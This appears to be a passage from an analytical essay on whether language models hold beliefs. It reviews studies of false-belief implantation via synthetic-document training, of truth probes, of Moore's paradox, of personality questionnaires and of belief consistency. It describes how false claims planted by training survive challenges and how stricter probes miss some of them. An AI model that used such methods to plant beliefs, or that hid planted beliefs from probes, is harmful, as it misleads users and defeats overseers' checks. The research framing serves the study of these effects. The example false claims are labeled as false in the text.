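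One claim was that cakes bake best at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Researchers could ask the model about this directly, but they also asked it to write software for an oven and to estimate how much a bakery spends maintaining its equipment. A model that only repeats the sentence about cakes will not use the higher temperature in these tasks.

Telling a model the claim affected its answers in such tasks, but the effect often disappeared when someone challenged the model. Editing worked poorly throughout. Training on invented documents usually changed answers across many tasks and survived challenges, though less well for absurd claims:

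| Kind of false claim | Example | Under scrutiny, after training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| A recent event the model had not learned about | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. | The model usually kept to the claim. |
| An earlier event | A golfer turned down a rival tour in 2022. | The model usually kept to the claim. |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. | The model usually kept to the claim. |
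| An obvious error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance. | The model often recognized the error. |

The model that had learned the false law of gravity is an example of an in-between believer. It used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when someone asked it to criticize a text that stated it. Whether we should say it believes the law depends on whether we want it to solve a problem or check a textbook. Averaging its scores on the two tasks would hide this difference, as averaging did for Juliet.

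The internal evidence depended on how strict the probes were. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true. Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and trained stricter probes to separate the falsehoods from the truths. These probes detected all the subtle and obvious errors, but missed all the false claims about recent events and three of the five about earlier events. However, a detectable difference need not mean disbelief, since the invented documents also had an unusual style.

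Slocum and colleagues discarded ambiguous answers, though one might expect a scale of belief depth to include them. If 40 answers fit a false claim, 20 fit the truth and 40 are unclear, discarding the unclear ones gives a belief rate of 67%, but only 40% of all answers fit the false claim. So even a graded measure can depend on how borderline cases are handled. Reporting how many answers were ambiguous would be a simple improvement.

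### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, since people are often unaware of the rain. The usual explanation is that someone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it. The absurdity disappears if she is only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet.

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models understand this. They used Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 models that anyone can download, from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families. For each of 200 claims, they asked the models whether it made sense for a speaker called Robin to say each of three things: an ordinary sentence, a sentence like Moore's and an outright contradiction. Overall, the models accepted sentences like Moore's less often than ordinary ones but more often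 than contradictions, as people do. When Robin was reading the first half aloud, acceptance of sentences like Moore's rose by 53 percentage points for models that reasoned before answering and by 40 for those that did not.

The models were less consistent when they had to explain Robin's words. In one scenario, Robin has evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most models predicted that she would say it was not safe, and that she would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet when told that she had said that sentence, many accepted the same scenario as a possible explanation.

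Zheng and colleagues checked whether the two kinds of judgment matched in 12 possible situations. They matched in all 12 for only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting. A rule that allowed one or two mismatches would pass more models. But reasoning made mismatches more common, and the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in over 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the written reasoning may not reflect how the models reached their answers.

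The experiment concerns how models understand another speaker's beliefs and does not show whether they have their own. But a chatbot that says "Paris is the capital of France, but I am a program and believe nothing" has itself produced one of Moore's sentences. Philosophers dispute whether the chatbot is asserting something or doing something more like reading aloud, and the answer determines whether the sentence is absurd.

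### Personality questionnaires

In work published in 2025, Greg Serapio-García and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to 18 language models. They found that the scores could be reliable and valid for some models under particular instructions, especially larger models trained to follow instructions. They could also change a model's apparent personality by changing the instructions.

Pengrui Han and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models' scores on personality questionnaires predict what the models do in other tasks. Training models to follow instructions made their answers steadier and made their traits correlate more as people's do, but the scores did not reliably predict behavior. Giving a model a persona changed how it described itself in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on what it did.

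A weak link between questionnaire scores and behavior is a more serious problem for models than for people, because a model may have learned from its training data which answers go together without having the corresponding habits. A stable extraversion score would then mainly reflect how the model answers questionnaires.

### Whether the dispositions go together

A vague concept of belief is useful only if having some of the dispositions predicts having others. High average scores do not show this. Suppose a model answers direct questions correctly about 80 facts out of 100, and correctly uses 70 of the 100 to solve problems. If all 70 are among the 80, then a correct direct answer raises the chance that the model can use the fact from 70% to 87.5%, and a wrong answer lowers it to zero. But if the two abilities are independent, the model will use 56 of the 80 facts it states correctly and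 14 of the other 20, which is 70% of each group. Its direct answers would then not help predict which facts it can use. Researchers have to compare the results fact by fact to distinguish these cases.

Researchers can also change one disposition and see whether others change with it. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), an early study of this kind, tested whether changing one belief also changed what followed from it and left unrelated beliefs the same. Slocum and colleagues' work on belief depth gives better evidence that dispositions can change together, because training on documents about cakes affected tasks as different as writing software and estimating costs.

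*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a similar effect in models trained on reactions that someone with a certain belief might have. In the six models the researchers checked most closely, answers to test items outside the range of the training shifted toward that belief by 14 to 23 percentage points. The shift was almost the same when they left out the test items that most resembled the training material. We would expect this if a belief's dispositions form a cluster, although shifts of this size allow many exceptions.

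Both experiments changed the models with additional training. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* finds that narrow training often makes models contradict themselves, so we should be careful about applying such results to ordinary models. Extra training may create a cluster that an ordinary model does not have, or break up one that it has.

Other findings count against a single cluster. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep the same belief as a line of reasoning gets longer. They used multiple-choice questions on which every option was acceptable, so that a model's ability to find the right answer would not affect the result. Larger size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also increased their logical failures, so it would be a mistake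 to infer good logic from such a model's steady beliefs.

The beliefs a model expresses can also vary with the setting. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* tested ten models in three settings before any extra training, and the belief chosen most often changed with the setting in six of the models. GPT-5.2 defended the moon landing as real under one personality and abandoned that position under another. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) argues that consistent answers to questions are evidence of belief only if one accepts answering questions as the right measure.

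The dispositions therefore cluster to some extent, but the evidence does not show that they cluster as tightly as in people, and none of these experiments gave people and models the same tests. The clusters also seem to depend more on the setting than they do in people. A user who has seen a model consistently state a fact and apply it in a few different tasks can reasonably expect the same in similar conversations. She has less reason to expect it after a developer has changed the model's personality or trained it further.
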